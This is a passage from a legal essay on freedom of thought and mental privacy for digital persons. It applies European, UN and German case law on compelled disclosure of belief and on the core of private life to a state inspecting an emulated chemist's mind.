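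Mendlow's right to mental integrity is not absolute either. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the US Supreme Court allowed a prison to medicate a seriously mentally ill inmate by force if he was dangerous and the treatment was in his medical interest. Mendlow goes further and accepts that police could use a stun grenade to disrupt a terrorist's intention to detonate a bomb. In his view, public necessity can justify intruding on a person's mind, but the person's wickedness cannot. His argument therefore protects the chemist firmly against punishment, but much less against measures the state can honestly describe as precautions. Article 18 of the ICCPR, by contrast, makes no exception for necessity.

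A state may still punish the chemist once she acts. Courts routinely consider what defendants intended, but in *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes* (2020), Mendlow argues that punishment should target the criminal action and not the accompanying mental state as a separate wrong. If the chemist sends her design to a buyer, a judge may consider whether she meant to help with a killing, but may not lengthen her sentence because she spent months enjoying the idea.

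### Pausing, slowing and refusing hardware

A government that wanted to punish a digital person for a thought would probably pause her, run her more slowly or refuse her extra hardware, and say that it only wants to keep people safe rather than admit that it is punishing her.

One way to tell punishment from precaution is to ask whether the state would do the same to someone blameless. Suppose a thief had hidden the hospital program in the memory of a digital person who knew nothing about it. If officials would pause that person for as long as they would pause the program's inventor, they are responding to the danger. If they would pause only the inventor, or would keep her paused after the hospitals had repaired their computers, they are punishing her for thinking of it.

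A measure that passes this test may still be unacceptable. Mendlow sees no barrier in principle to detaining people for their thoughts alone, but the state would have to show that nothing less intrusive would protect the public. He doubts that it ever could. Even American laws that allow the detention of "sexually violent predators" require proof of past violence. Inspecting a digital person might give the state better evidence of danger, but it would also have more alternatives to detention, such as screening her outgoing messages. A finished program that she could release instantly makes a stronger case for pausing her than a weapon that somebody would still have to build.

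A pause is an unusual kind of detention because the detained person can't think. A human prisoner may come to regret a plan, but a paused person resumes with exactly the intention she had when she stopped. The pause therefore removes the chance to change her mind that Duff wants the law to preserve, and it makes her no safer to release. It is useful only if someone uses the time to reduce the danger in another way, for instance by repairing the hospital computers.

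While she was paused, her friends would age and her work would go to others. She would feel nothing, so a court that looked only for suffering might find no serious harm. Officials would have little incentive to restart her, because a paused person costs almost nothing to keep and cannot complain, and an indefinite pause could amount to death in practice.

The rules on forced psychiatric treatment suggest some limits on pausing a digital person. Shaheed reports that the Human Rights Committee accepts such treatment only as a last resort, for the shortest appropriate time and with legal safeguards. He also cites a former UN expert on health, who warned that findings of dangerousness often rest on prejudice instead of evidence. The safeguards for a pause would have to include a fixed end date and a lawyer who remains active while the client is paused.

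Slowing is often milder because the chemist can still reconsider, consult a lawyer and appeal. It can also delay her design considerably. If the design needed another 1,000 hours of thought, she would finish it in an hour at a thousand times human speed, but in almost six weeks at human speed. She would still experience the same amount of time to think, and she would think no slower than a human chemist. Slowing her to a hundredth of human speed would be much harsher, since she could hardly hold a conversation with anyone outside.

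O'Callaghan and colleagues distinguish thoughts as products from thinking as a process, and hold that both deserve protection. Slowing or pausing a digital person leaves every finished thought intact but interferes with the process. A state could therefore fully respect the contents of the chemist's mind and still stop her from thinking. Calling the measure a precaution would answer the charge of punishment, but the state would still face the charge that it restricts thought.

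Refusing extra hardware is easier to defend when it resembles an ordinary licensing decision. Acquiring a data centre is an outward act, and a state may ask the buyer what it is for, as it does with explosives. A general cap, like rationing computing power, punishes no one, but refusing the chemist what everyone else may buy because of an idea she once considered would punish her for a thought. The Human Rights Committee already treats denying people jobs or medical care because of their beliefs as possible coercion, and computing power would matter to the chemist at least as much.

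### Supplying the means of thought

Protecting human thought mostly means leaving people alone. A person with food and sleep will think without government help, but a digital person needs a processor to think. If her hosting company switches her off over an unpaid bill, her thinking stops, even though no official has read, punished or altered her thoughts.

That is why the enabling environment matters more for digital persons. UN bodies commonly hold that states must respect, protect and fulfil human rights, which includes duties to act as well as duties of restraint. Shaheed reports that several people he consulted wanted to apply this to freedom of thought, but what the duty would require was uncertain. The examples are modest. In a case against Kyrgyzstan, the Human Rights Committee linked freedom of thought and expression to a right of access to state-held information, in that case death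 penalty statistics. Shaheed recommends public education, plural media and open internet access.

The nearest precedent for a digital person concerns disability. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has said that a lack of access to information and communication may seriously undermine disabled people's freedom of thought, and it asks states to support internet access and other means of communication. People who depend on technology to take part in intellectual life may therefore have a claim to it. However, a digital person would need the machinery that does its thinking, and supplying that is considerably different from helping someone obtain information.

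Some of the people Shaheed cites deny that freedom of thought obliges a state to make anyone capable of thinking. Human law supports them to some extent. A starving person can't think well, but lawyers treat starvation under the rights to food and life, not freedom of thought. A digital person's basic running time could likewise come under the right to life, and freedom of thought would then cover what she does with that time.

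This division would work for an instance that someone had switched off, but it works less well for one running with too little memory to follow an argument to its end. She is alive but cannot form or test a serious opinion, and freedom of thought describes her loss better than the right to life does.

A positive duty could not be absolute in the way the ban on punishment is, because a state can refrain from punishing any number of people but cannot supply unlimited hardware. The chemist could fork a thousand times and claim a full share for each instance. A workable duty would probably guarantee each person enough hardware to think at about human speed with a reliable memory, and might limit claims from copies made merely to collect more. The state would not have to pay for the chemist's weapon simulation, even if it could not forbid her to run it on her own machines.

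### The danger of an official standard

Other critics accept that conditions matter but do not want governments to define them. Shaheed records their warning that a state could use a duty to create ideal conditions for thought as an excuse to control channels of information, spread propaganda or run re-education campaigns. For example, a government could close newspapers and claim to be protecting its citizens from confusion.

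The risk that a state will control thought by supplying the conditions for it is more serious for digital persons. A human reader can ignore an official newspaper or compare it with what the neighbours have seen. A state that supplied a digital person's hardware, memory and connections could influence nearly everything that reached her and how long she had to consider it. Officials might decide that healthy thinking needs a certain speed, a certain set of facts and regular breaks from upsetting subjects, and each requirement could seem to be for her benefit. If the state were her only supplier, declining to fund a line of thought would have the same effect as forbidding it.

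The safer arrangement is to guarantee digital persons a fixed amount of computing power without defining good thinking. They could use this allowance with competing hosts, and an independent body could set its size by a general rule. The amount would not depend on what anyone thought about, and the state could not withdraw it as a penalty. Taxpayers would sometimes pay for the running time in which someone like the chemist works on a weapon. But a government that wanted to pay only for harmless thinking would first have to find out what she was thinking, by asking her or inspecting her thoughts.

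## Forcing a person to reveal beliefs

Judges have ruled far more on states asking people about their beliefs than on states inspecting their minds directly. Since 2008 the European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly ruled against governments that made people reveal their religious beliefs, usually through a minor official procedure such as taking an oath or filling in a form. These rulings are the closest precedent for a state that wants to know what a digital person thinks, although none of them involved a machine that could read thoughts directly.

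### Oaths in Greek courtrooms

In November 2005, Theodoros Alexandridis went to an Athens court to take the oath that Greece required of new lawyers. The presiding judge invited him to place his right hand on the Gospels and swear. He told her that he was not an Orthodox Christian and asked to make a solemn declaration instead, and she let him. The official record, a standard form, still stated that he had sworn on the Gospels.

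In *Affaire Alexandridis c. Grèce* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 9 of the European Convention, even though Alexandridis was allowed to avoid the religious oath and was not penalised. Greek procedure presumed that every new lawyer was Orthodox and wanted to take that oath. He could avoid it only by announcing that he was not Orthodox, so he had to reveal part of what he believed. The government argued that he had brought the wrong form, and that any duty to disclose was in the public interest and proportionate. The judges answered that court staff should have told him about the right form, if it existed, and they did not weigh the public interest.

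The judges also stated a general rule, which later judgments repeat. People have a right not to disclose their religion or beliefs, and not to be obliged to act in a way that would let others infer whether they hold such beliefs. Officials may not inquire into a person's beliefs or oblige the person to express them.

Greek criminal courts also presumed that witnesses were Orthodox. The European Court of Human Rights' *Information Note no. 131* (2010) summarises *Dimitras v Greece*, brought by people who had appeared as witnesses or complainants in 2006 and 2007. Each time, they had to explain that they were not Orthodox, and sometimes that they were atheists or Jews, to get the standard wording of the record changed. The Court unanimously found a violation and awarded them €15,000 jointly. Witnesses in Greek civil cases could already choose between an oath and a declaration without giving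 a reason, which suggests that the criminal courts had no need to ask.

Some of the same applicants, who were human rights campaigners, won again at the European Court of Human Rights in *Affaire Dimitras et autres c. Grèce (No 2)* (2011), after another 34 appearances in 2008. According to a document on Lexploria, a legal research site, Greece amended its code of criminal procedure in 2012 to let witnesses choose either form without further formalities.

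### A blank box and a missing mark

Sinan Işık belongs to Turkey's Alevi community. Some Alevi scholars regard their faith as a separate religion, and others regard it as the original form of Islam. Işık's identity card listed his religion as "Islam", and he asked a court to change it to "Alevi". The court rejected his request after consulting the state's Directorate of Religious Affairs, which classed his faith as an interpretation of Islam. On appeal, he also objected to having to disclose any religion on the card.

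In 2006, while Sinan Işık's complaint was before the European Court of Human Rights, Turkey began to let people ask in writing for the religion box on their identity cards to be left blank. In *Case of Sinan Işık v. Turkey* (2010), six of the seven judges held that this did not cure the breach. They reasoned that asking for a blank might itself reveal something to officials about a person's attitude to religion, and that on a card with a religion box, a blank "inevitably has a specific connotation". Turks had to show these cards when they enrolled at school, did military service or went through an identity check, so people with a blank would stand out repeatedly. The judges suggested that Turkey remove the box altogether.

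Judge Cabral Barreto dissented, pointing out that an Alevi, a Christian, a Jew and an atheist could all ask for a blank, and officials would not learn what any of them believed. But the majority objected to the state singling these people out at all, which is a reasonable concern in a country where most people belong to one religion.

*Grzelak v Poland* (2010) concerned an even smaller mark, a dash on a school report. A Polish boy did not attend religion classes and his school offered no ethics class, so his reports had a dash in the space for "Religion/Ethics". The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 9 of the Convention* explains that a grade there would not have shown which class he had taken. The dash showed that he had taken neither, which exposed him to stigma. The Court found discrimination in his enjoyment of freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Similar Polish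 complaints had failed in 1996 and 2001, so judges have not always taken such inferences seriously.

*Papageorgiou v Greece* (2019) concerned parents on two small islands who wanted their daughters excused from compulsory religion classes. The parents had to sign a declaration that the girls were not Orthodox Christians, and a false declaration was a crime. The Court found a breach of the parents' right to have their convictions respected in their children's education, a right it interpreted in light of Article 9. The declaration allowed others to infer what the family believed, and the risk of exposure could deter parents from applying, especially in a small community where almost everyone shared one faith.

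### When a state may ask

People who want special treatment may have to give a reason for it. In *Kosteski v the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (2006), an employee had missed work on two Muslim holidays. The Court accepted that the state could require some evidence that he was a Muslim before granting him the paid leave reserved for Muslims.

Greece's highest administrative court had made a similar distinction in 2001, in a judgment that the European Court of Human Rights quotes. It distinguished people who volunteer a belief to claim an exemption, for instance from military service or religious education, from people whose beliefs officials set out to discover. Greece later lost *Papageorgiou* over the exemption from religious education. Disclosing a belief to get that exemption is hardly voluntary if the only alternative is to attend the classes.

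The Court has also allowed some forced disclosures from which others can infer a person's beliefs. German employees had to give their employers a tax card, and two dashes on Wasmuth's card showed that he belonged to no church for which the state collected tax. Law and Pluralism's *Wasmuth v. Germany* (2011) records that the judges agreed this interfered with his freedom of religion but found it proportionate, since the card was meant only to tell the employer not to deduct church tax.

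*Wasmuth* raises doubt about whether the rule is absolute. In *Işık* the judges placed the right not to disclose one's beliefs within the forum internum, which should rule out any balancing. Yet they also called it the negative side of the freedom to manifest a religion, which can be limited. In *Dimitras* the judges asked whether the disclosure was proportionate to the proper administration of justice, a test that does not apply to an absolute right. Even the firmest sentence in *Işık* rejects only a reading of Article 9 that would permit "every kind of compulsion", which is compatible with permitting some kinds. Governments have usually lost these cases, but a government with a stronger reason than the convenience of court staff might win.

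### The right to remain silent

The chemist has a broader text to rely on under the ICCPR. The European rule on disclosure mentions only religion and belief, whereas the Human Rights Committee's ban in *General comment No. 22* also mentions thoughts and has no exception.

The UN Human Rights Committee returned to the subject in *Jong-nam Kim et al. v. The Republic of Korea* (2013), a complaint by 388 Jehovah's Witnesses who were each sentenced to 18 months in prison for refusing military service. South Korea offered no civilian alternative. The Committee found a violation and held that freedom of thought, conscience and religion includes the right not to declare one's conscientious beliefs. It reasoned that without an alternative, believers could lose the choice of whether to declare their beliefs, because they had to either commit a crime or act against their conscience.

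Walter Kälin, a member of the Committee, agreed with the outcome but found this argument hard to follow. Objectors who apply for civilian service have to explain why, so offering that alternative would not spare them from declaring their beliefs. In his view, the absolute right not to reveal one's thoughts is "the right to remain silent" and does not entitle a person to claim an exemption without giving the state reasons. Two other members, Gerald Neuman and Yuji Iwasawa, also noted that people who seek religious exemptions ordinarily have to assert their beliefs.

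Kälin's version is narrower than the majority's, but it fits the emulated chemist's case well. She is asking only to keep quiet about a design she has shown to nobody, not for an exemption, tax relief or a place in a different class. His opinion does not bind the Committee, but the members who disagreed with him wanted to extend absolute protection further, so nothing in the case suggests that silence deserves less than absolute protection.

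### From religious belief to a weapon design

Applying these precedents to an inspection of the chemist's mind requires several steps, the first of which is to extend them from belief to knowledge. Every European case described here concerned religion or the lack of it, and the judges gave reasons suited to that subject: religion is part of a believer's identity, it is among the most intimate facts about a person, and disclosing it may lead to discrimination.

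These reasons apply only partly to a weapon design. Working out how to spread a poison does not make a chemist part of a persecuted minority. If the design became known, people would treat the chemist differently, but many would have a better reason than prejudice. The concern about intimacy applies more easily, since unfinished reasoning can be as private as a prayer.

The Human Rights Committee's wording avoids this difficulty if a design counts as a "thought". Teitgen's wish to protect suspects from forced confessions also suggests that the European drafters cared about more than creeds. But no judgment has extended the rule on disclosure beyond creeds, so in Europe the chemist would be asking for a new ruling.

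### Discovery without any conduct

Inspection could reveal a person's beliefs without compelling her to do anything. Alexandridis had to speak and Işık had to carry a card, but officials could read the chemist's beliefs while she thought about something else. A government might argue that she had revealed nothing because she had not acted.

In *Işık*, the European Court of Human Rights held that authorities may neither "seek to discover" a person's religious beliefs nor oblige the person to disclose them. The rule therefore covers more than forced disclosure. An inspector who reads a person's mind to learn their beliefs is seeking to discover them, whether or not the person cooperates. The judges were probably thinking of questionnaires, but it would be odd if the rule stopped officials from asking about beliefs yet let them read the answer directly from the person's mind.

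*Stavropoulos v Greece* (2020) also counts against a strict requirement of conduct by the person. A Greek registry office had added "choice of name" to a birth certificate by hand, which implied that the child had not been christened. The Court found a violation even though officials, not the child, had made the entry. The case is only partly comparable to a secret inspection, because the harm lay in what other people could read on the certificate, while the results of a secret inspection might stay with the state.

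Requiring digital persons to run on hardware that officials can read would come closer to *Işık*. The chemist cannot live without running, just as Işık could not deal with a school or an army office without his card. If running gave officials material from which to infer her beliefs, the law would be forcing her into revealing conduct at every moment of her existence.

Alegre's *Rethinking Freedom of Thought for the 21st Century* (2017) raises the same problem for human beings. She cites a 2015 Cambridge University study in which researchers used people's Facebook likes to learn more about their personalities than close friends and family knew. The users had chosen to click, but many had no idea how much a stranger could infer. Alegre considers it arguable that this use of data interferes with freedom of thought. If she is right, extracting the information is itself the interference, even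 if the person doesn't notice. But she is arguing that the law should develop, and the European judgments cover only inferences from behaviour the state has forced on someone.

### What witnesses must tell

States make people reveal what is in their minds. A witness to a robbery has to describe what she remembers, and a court may fine or jail her if she refuses. In *Wanner v Germany* (2018), the European Court rejected a complaint from a man whom a German court had required to testify about an offence for which he already had a final conviction. The applicants in *Dimitras* did not dispute that they had to give evidence, and objected only to having to announce their religion beforehand.

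So the ban on forced disclosure cannot cover everything a person knows. A government could argue that the chemist's design is the kind of knowledge witnesses provide, and that an inspection merely collects it more reliably.

The comparison with a witness is imperfect. A court needs a witness's memory because it is evidence of an event, which other people may also have seen. The weapon design is not evidence of anything that has happened, so asking a person to reveal it is more like asking what robberies she has imagined than what she saw on the night of a robbery. This would change if someone had already used the weapon and investigators needed to know how it worked.

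The privilege against self-incrimination would not help the chemist much. It lets people withhold answers that could expose them to prosecution, and Wanner could no longer rely on it once his conviction was final. If thinking up a weapon is no crime, she has nothing to incriminate herself of, so she would have to depend on freedom of thought instead.

### Whether reading a mind is worse than compelling speech

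A person under pressure to speak can still refuse. Each of the 388 Korean objectors went to prison rather than do military service, and a witness can accept a jail sentence rather than answer. Inspecting a person's mind removes that choice, along with her control over how she presents her thoughts. If the chemist had to testify, she could explain that she worked out the weapon's design to see whether a vaccine would stop it. An inspector might find the design without learning why she made it, or mistake an idea she had rejected for one she held.

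Compelled speech is worse in other respects, because it makes people take part in their own exposure. The San Marino politicians in *Buscarini v San Marino* (1999) had to swear on the Gospels or lose their seats in parliament, which was wrong largely because it made them profess a faith. An inspection doesn't make anyone profess anything or choose between lying and being punished. It could also be narrower, since ten hours of questioning about a weapon would probably reveal more about the chemist's friends and politics than a search of one file.

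A government could also cite *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), in which the European Court held that the privilege against self-incrimination does not cover material that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as a blood sample. A design in the chemist's memory exists whether or not she wants to talk about it, but so does a prayer she has memorised. If being stored in memory were enough to make a thought comparable to blood, officials could read any belief a person had already formed, and the ban on forced disclosure would protect almost nothing.

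Compelled speech therefore involves a wrong that inspection avoids, but inspection does more damage to a person's interest in keeping thoughts private. It would be strange to forbid officials to threaten the chemist with a fine for her silence but allow them to use a method that makes her silence useless. Bublitz defends the witness summons on the ground that a duty to testify need not interfere directly with thought. That defence does not extend to inspection, because its whole purpose is direct access to thought.

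### Beliefs, plans and a single answer

A state scan that reports beliefs, for example that the chemist is a Catholic or thinks humanity ought to end, comes closest to the European cases. Officials would be trying to discover her convictions, and her passivity would not excuse them. Judging by *Dimitras* and *Wasmuth*, a European government could still try to argue that the scan was proportionate, but the Human Rights Committee's wording rules out that argument.

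A scan that reports plans is harder to classify. The European disclosure cases do not mention plans, although the Court has treated an intention to vote for a party as a thought within the inner sphere. A plan can also reveal a belief. If the report showed that the chemist meant to release the poison during one church's services, officials could infer what she thought of that church. Leaving the target out of the report would prevent that inference but make the report much less useful to the police. Under the ICCPR the plan is a thought, so the ban on compelled disclosure covers it if an inspection counts as compulsion.

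The scan a government would be most tempted to use would return only "dangerous design found" or "not found". Officials would learn nothing about her religion, her politics or even how the weapon worked. The government would cite *Wasmuth*, where the dashes revealed little and served one limited purpose.

But a short answer can still be a disclosure. Alexandridis revealed only part of his beliefs by stating what he was not, and the disclosure in Grzelak's case was a single dash. The rule also covers inferences that a person does *not* hold a belief, so "not found" is a disclosure too, though one that most people would welcome. Whether an answer reveals a belief depends on the question asked. A scan that returned only "apostate found" or "not found" would be just as brief, and it would clearly conflict with these judgments. If a design is a thought, a yes-or-no report that someone has a design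 reveals a thought, although far less of it than a full description would.

The number of questions also matters. One yes-or-no answer separates people into two groups, but twenty independent answers can distinguish about a million possibilities (2<sup>20</sup>). Officials who could keep changing the question could reconstruct much of the design, or of the chemist's politics, from one-word answers. A scan limited to one fixed question would avoid this, but it would still have to search her mind to produce its answer. How far that search intrudes is a question for privacy law.

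An error in the scan would lead back to compelled speech. If the scan misidentified a pesticide as a dangerous design, the chemist would have to explain her research or open more of her mind to clear herself. The Greek witnesses were in much the same position, since they had to describe their beliefs to correct the court's presumptions about them.

Making the scan voluntary would not necessarily solve the problem. If most digital persons chose to have "not found" entered on their public identity records, employers and hosting companies would soon notice who had no entry. They would have trouble telling a digital person who refused the scan on principle from one who was hiding a weapon. In *Işık* the judges objected to the religion box whether filling it in was obligatory or optional, because people could also draw conclusions from a blank.

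## Treating mind inspection as a question of privacy

Whether a government can justify searching the chemist's mind, even for a one-word answer, depends on which right protects her. Article 18 of the ICCPR allows no justification for interfering with freedom of thought. But if the search interferes only with privacy, which Article 17 of the ICCPR and Article 8 of the European Convention protect, a good enough reason may justify it.

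Ligthart and colleagues define mental privacy broadly, as a right not to reveal any unexpressed mental state. In their view, the ordinary right to privacy already includes it, so its protection is normally qualified. Freedom of expression adds some qualified protection, because it includes the freedom to say nothing. Shaheed treats mental privacy as a core attribute of freedom of thought, which would make it absolute.

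Ligthart and colleagues warn lawyers not to assume that absolute protection covers mental privacy. They accept that there may be compelling reasons to give some secrets, such as political opinions, absolute protection, and that mind-reading techniques may strengthen those reasons. But advocates of absolute protection have to make that case and explain how it fits with existing duties, such as a witness's duty to testify. The Human Rights Committee's ban on compelled disclosure does not settle which right governs an inspection, since the Committee based it on Articles 17 and 18 together.

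### The test for a justified interference

Article 17 prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy but does not list the aims a state may pursue. The Human Rights Committee takes "arbitrary" to mean that even an interference the law permits must be reasonable in the circumstances. Article 8 requires an interference to be in accordance with the law and "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several listed aims, including national security, public safety and the prevention of crime.

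Judges first look for a legal basis, meaning a public law clear enough for people to foresee when officials may use it. A law allowing inspection for "suspicious thinking" would probably be too vague, but one that named particular kinds of weapon might be clear enough. The state must then show a legitimate aim, and preventing a mass killing clearly qualifies.

Necessity is harder to show, because the state may be able to guard ingredients or screen the chemist's outgoing messages instead of inspecting her mind. Proportionality then requires judges to weigh what the inspection would achieve against how deeply it intrudes. They also look for safeguards against abuse, such as independent approval, time limits, deletion of irrelevant material and a way to complain afterwards.

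Treating inspection under Article 17 instead of Article 18 would also weaken the chemist's position in an emergency. Article 4(2) does not list privacy among the rights that no state may suspend, so a government could try to suspend it to the extent that the crisis strictly required.

### Scanning everyone, scanning suspects and scanning on a warrant

A government that scanned every digital person could satisfy the first parts of the test. It could publish a precise law and argue truthfully that no other method would find a design that had left no outward trace. Proportionality would be harder to show, because almost everyone it scanned would be hiding nothing dangerous, and even a small error rate would produce many false alarms.

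In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk if independent bodies authorise and review the operation, although it found the British safeguards inadequate. A government would cite that judgment to defend a universal scan. But intercepted messages were at least sent to somebody, whereas a scan would collect what people had told no one. That difference ought to be enough for a court to reject a universal scan, though it might decide otherwise if the threat were large enough.

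Scanning only suspects would spare most people. Police normally suspect someone of an offence, and the chemist commits no offence by thinking, so the law would have to allow inspection on suspicion of dangerous knowledge, which most experts on infectious disease have. The safeguard would be weak if the officials who wanted the scan also decided whether their suspicion was good enough.

Requiring a warrant would leave the decision to inspect a mind to an independent judge. McCarthy-Jones notes that judges can already authorise searches of people's homes and finds it "not immediately obvious" that minds should be different. He imagines a warrant for a "mental search", in which officials run an algorithm over all the available data about a person, scan the person's brain, or do both. He also recognises the dangers, and discusses Bublitz's thought experiment in which machines in airports, banks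 and parks scan people for outward signs of forbidden mental states.

McCarthy-Jones adds that most exceptions to mental privacy would make sense only if people could justifiably be punished for the thoughts a search revealed. This claim is too strong for the chemist's case, because officials who found her design could develop an antidote or restrict an ingredient without punishing her.

A warrant for her mind would have to be at least as specific as one for a house. It would name the design, identify the parts of her memory that officials could open, and set a time limit. The judge would also need evidence from outside her mind, such as the logs of a chemical database she had rented or testimony from a fork. If she had worked entirely from memory and told no one, there would be no such evidence, and a conscientious judge would have to refuse the warrant.

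Warrants would therefore work best against people who had already left traces, whom ordinary policing might also catch. They would be least effective against designs worked out entirely in private, which are the main reason to worry about digital persons. Of the three regimes, only the universal scan would reliably find the chemist, but it is the hardest to justify.

### What a qualified right gains and gives up

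Treating inspection as a privacy question has practical advantages. Courts already know how to apply the privacy test. They could uphold an ordinary witness summons without denying that a memory is a thought, and protect a trivial preference without deciding whether it was important enough for Article 18. They could also order officials to replace a broad scan with a narrower one. A qualified right that judges apply strictly might even protect people better than an absolute right that judges keep narrowing to avoid awkward results.

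The main drawback is that the chemist would usually lose. Once a judge has to weigh one person's privacy against the possible deaths of a million people, the outcome depends largely on how likely officials say those deaths are, and their evidence may be secret. Time and staff also wouldn't limit the number of mind inspections the way they limit house searches.

Mind inspection can also harm people who are never inspected. McCarthy-Jones argues that people who cannot keep their thoughts private will start to censor them, sometimes without noticing. He cites an experiment by Eriksen and Kuethe, who asked participants what each of 15 words brought to mind and gave them an electric shock for five of their responses. When the participants repeated the task without shocks, they gave the punished responses less often, and some did not realise that the shocks were the reason. The experiment involved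 spoken words and immediate pain, so it is only indirect evidence of how the distant possibility of a search would affect silent thought. But a chemist who feared inspection might well avoid the subject of poisons, including work on antidotes.

Privacy law also depends heavily on statutes, and legislators wrote the newest ones with brains in mind. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi 2026) explains that California and Colorado define neural data in terms of measurements of the nervous system, and that Chile's constitution specially protects brain activity. A digital person has no nervous system, so a state could read all her thoughts without collecting any "neural data" in that sense.

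Horiuchi gives the example of an employer who receives a score that labels a job applicant emotionally unstable. The score may come from a wearable brain sensor or from the applicant's old online posts. The applicant is in much the same position either way, but the law may treat the two cases very differently. UNESCO's 2025 Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology points towards a wider rule, under which states would apply the same principles to neural and non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states. The chemist's internal records would fit that description much better, but the Recommendation does not bind states.

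### The German core of private life

German constitutional law combines absolute and qualified protection of privacy. The Federal Constitutional Court recognises a core of private life that the state may never enter, because human dignity is inviolable. Outside the core, the state may interfere if it has a proportionate reason. It is hard to decide what belongs in the core, and the Court's judges have disagreed about it.

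The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 14 September 1989* (1989) concerned a man convicted of killing a woman in August 1985. On a psychologist's advice, he had written diary-like notes about his loneliness, rage and fear that he would commit a sexual offence. He wrote them 17 and 8 months before the killing and did not discuss them with anyone. Investigators found them in his room at his parents' house, and the trial court relied on three of them despite his lawyer's objection.

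All eight judges asked whether the writer wanted to keep the notes secret, whether the content was highly personal, and how strongly it affected other people or the community. A diary is not automatically in the core. Notes about planning a specific crime fall outside it, so officials may look through a diary for them, though only with the utmost restraint.

The judges then split four to four on the notes themselves. One group would admit them, reasoning that by writing his thoughts down, the man had released them from an inner domain that he alone controlled. To these judges, the notes did not describe a plan, but they helped to explain the killing and showed that he was dangerous. The other group considered the notes an inner monologue on paper that affected nobody in itself and could be linked to the crime only in hindsight. A tie cannot establish a violation of the constitution, so the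 man lost.

The judges who wanted to exclude the notes had the better argument on one point. Almost anything a suspect has written about himself may help a court understand him. If that is enough to take a text out of the core, the core stops protecting people as soon as the police suspect them, which is when they need it.

Fifteen years later, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004* (2004) upheld a constitutional amendment that let police bug homes, but found the legislation implementing it partly unconstitutional. Under the amendment, police need specific facts that point to a particularly serious crime. Other methods must be futile or disproportionately difficult, and a panel of three judges must normally approve a warrant with a time limit.

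Even if police meet all those conditions, they may not intrude on the core, and the Court refused to weigh the core against the needs of law enforcement. Before they listen, police must assess whether they are likely to hear core material. They may not listen to a person who is alone or with close confidants unless there are specific signs that what is said will concern a crime. If they record core material by accident, they must stop, delete it and not use it. An independent body, rather than the investigators alone, must decide whether they may use what they have collected.

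### Why talking to oneself is different

The Constitutional Court held that the core does not cover conversations about crimes someone has committed. A person who tells a friend about a robbery they committed intends the friend to understand, and the friend may help, object or go to the police. The conversation can therefore affect other people, and the state may have a legitimate interest in it. By contrast, remarks that reveal only feelings or impressions do not lose protection just because they might explain a motive.

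In *1 StR 140/05* (2005), the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest criminal court, ruled on a suspect's words to himself. Police investigating the fatal beating of a farmer had bugged the man's room in a rehabilitation clinic. After a colleague phoned to say that detectives had asked her about his aggression, he exclaimed to himself that he should have shot "him" in the head. The trial court took this as a reflection on how he had killed the farmer. The BGH overturned the murder conviction and ordered a new trial because the outburst belonged to the core of private life. He had addressed nobody and had left no record of his own that others might find.

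The evidence in the BGH's *2 StR 509/10* (2011) was much more damaging. After a woman disappeared, police bugged her husband's car. Alone in the car, he muttered that "we" had killed her and addressed his sister by name. The trial court treated this as close to a confession and convicted him, his sister and her husband of murder. The BGH overturned all three convictions.

The judges gave several reasons for protecting what the husband said. He was alone and believed nobody could hear him, and he may not have been fully aware that he was speaking. His words vanished as he spoke them and were identical to his inner thoughts. The judges therefore held that the content of a soliloquy is not decisive, even if it concerns a killing. A diary is different because its author has written the thoughts down, perhaps going over them again while writing.

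### The chemist under German law

The soliloquy rulings give the chemist her strongest protection. If the state may not use words a man mutters to himself because they are so close to his thoughts, it can hardly have more right to use the thoughts themselves. Under these rulings, it should not matter that she is thinking about a weapon.

The diary decision is less helpful, because a digital person's thoughts may not be fleeting. Her hardware might automatically store every step of her reasoning. A prosecutor could compare that record to a diary, but the comparison is weak if she has no choice about the storage. The judges who admitted the notes stressed that the man had put his thoughts on paper and so exposed them to other people. A person whose memory works by writing to a disk has done nothing similar. But if she exported the finished design to a rented server, it would look much more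 like a diary.

The content of an exported design would then matter. She has not decided to use the design, so it is not a plan for a specific crime. But it is hardly "highly personal" in the way that fear or sexual desire is, and it could affect many people. Four of the judges in 1989 also treated a writer's dangerousness as a reason to place notes outside the core. A court that followed them could easily place her design outside the core too, and would then ask whether reading it was proportionate.

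If she discussed the design with a buyer, the 2004 judgment would offer her little protection, since they would be talking about a concrete crime. A conversation with a fork is harder to classify, because the fork might count as a close confidant. Police would then need specific signs of a crime before they could listen.

All these cases concerned evidence for a criminal trial, whereas a government inspecting the chemist would want to prevent an attack. In 2005 the BGH left open whether officials might use a soliloquy solely to avert danger, for instance if a kidnapper talking to himself revealed where he was holding a child. The state would have a weaker case against the chemist than against the kidnapper, because she has no captive and has not begun an attack. The Federal Constitutional Court has also said that even overriding public interests cannot justify entering the core, which leaves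 little room for an exception based on prevention, though the BGH hesitated to rule one out when a life might be at stake.

German law is firmer about universal scanning. The Constitutional Court held that blanket surveillance across time and place is generally impermissible because it will almost inevitably pick up highly personal conversations. Prolonged monitoring of nearly everything a person does, which could produce a personality profile, is incompatible with human dignity. A complete scan of a mind seems to fit that description as well as anything could.

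A narrower scan faces a different obstacle, because the Court forbids officials to enter the core to find out whether it contains what they want. Police can usually predict from the location whether they would be entering the core, since people in an office mostly talk about business and people at home often do not. A digital person might keep a separate workspace for commercial projects, which officials could treat somewhat like an office. In her general memory they would have no such guide, so they would have to read her thoughts to learn which ones they were forbidden to read.

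### An inspector that forgets

Bostrom and Shulman suggest a way to search computers without exposing what people legitimately keep private. The inspector would be a digital mind with full access to the hardware. It would report whether criminal activity was taking place and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public, so anyone could check how it worked.

This would be much better than inspection by a human official. A police officer who reads a diary cannot choose to forget it, and may gossip, take bribes or recognise a neighbour. If the inspector worked as described, the chemist's religion, friendships and embarrassing memories would stay private. If she trusted the inspector, she might also feel less pressure to censor herself.

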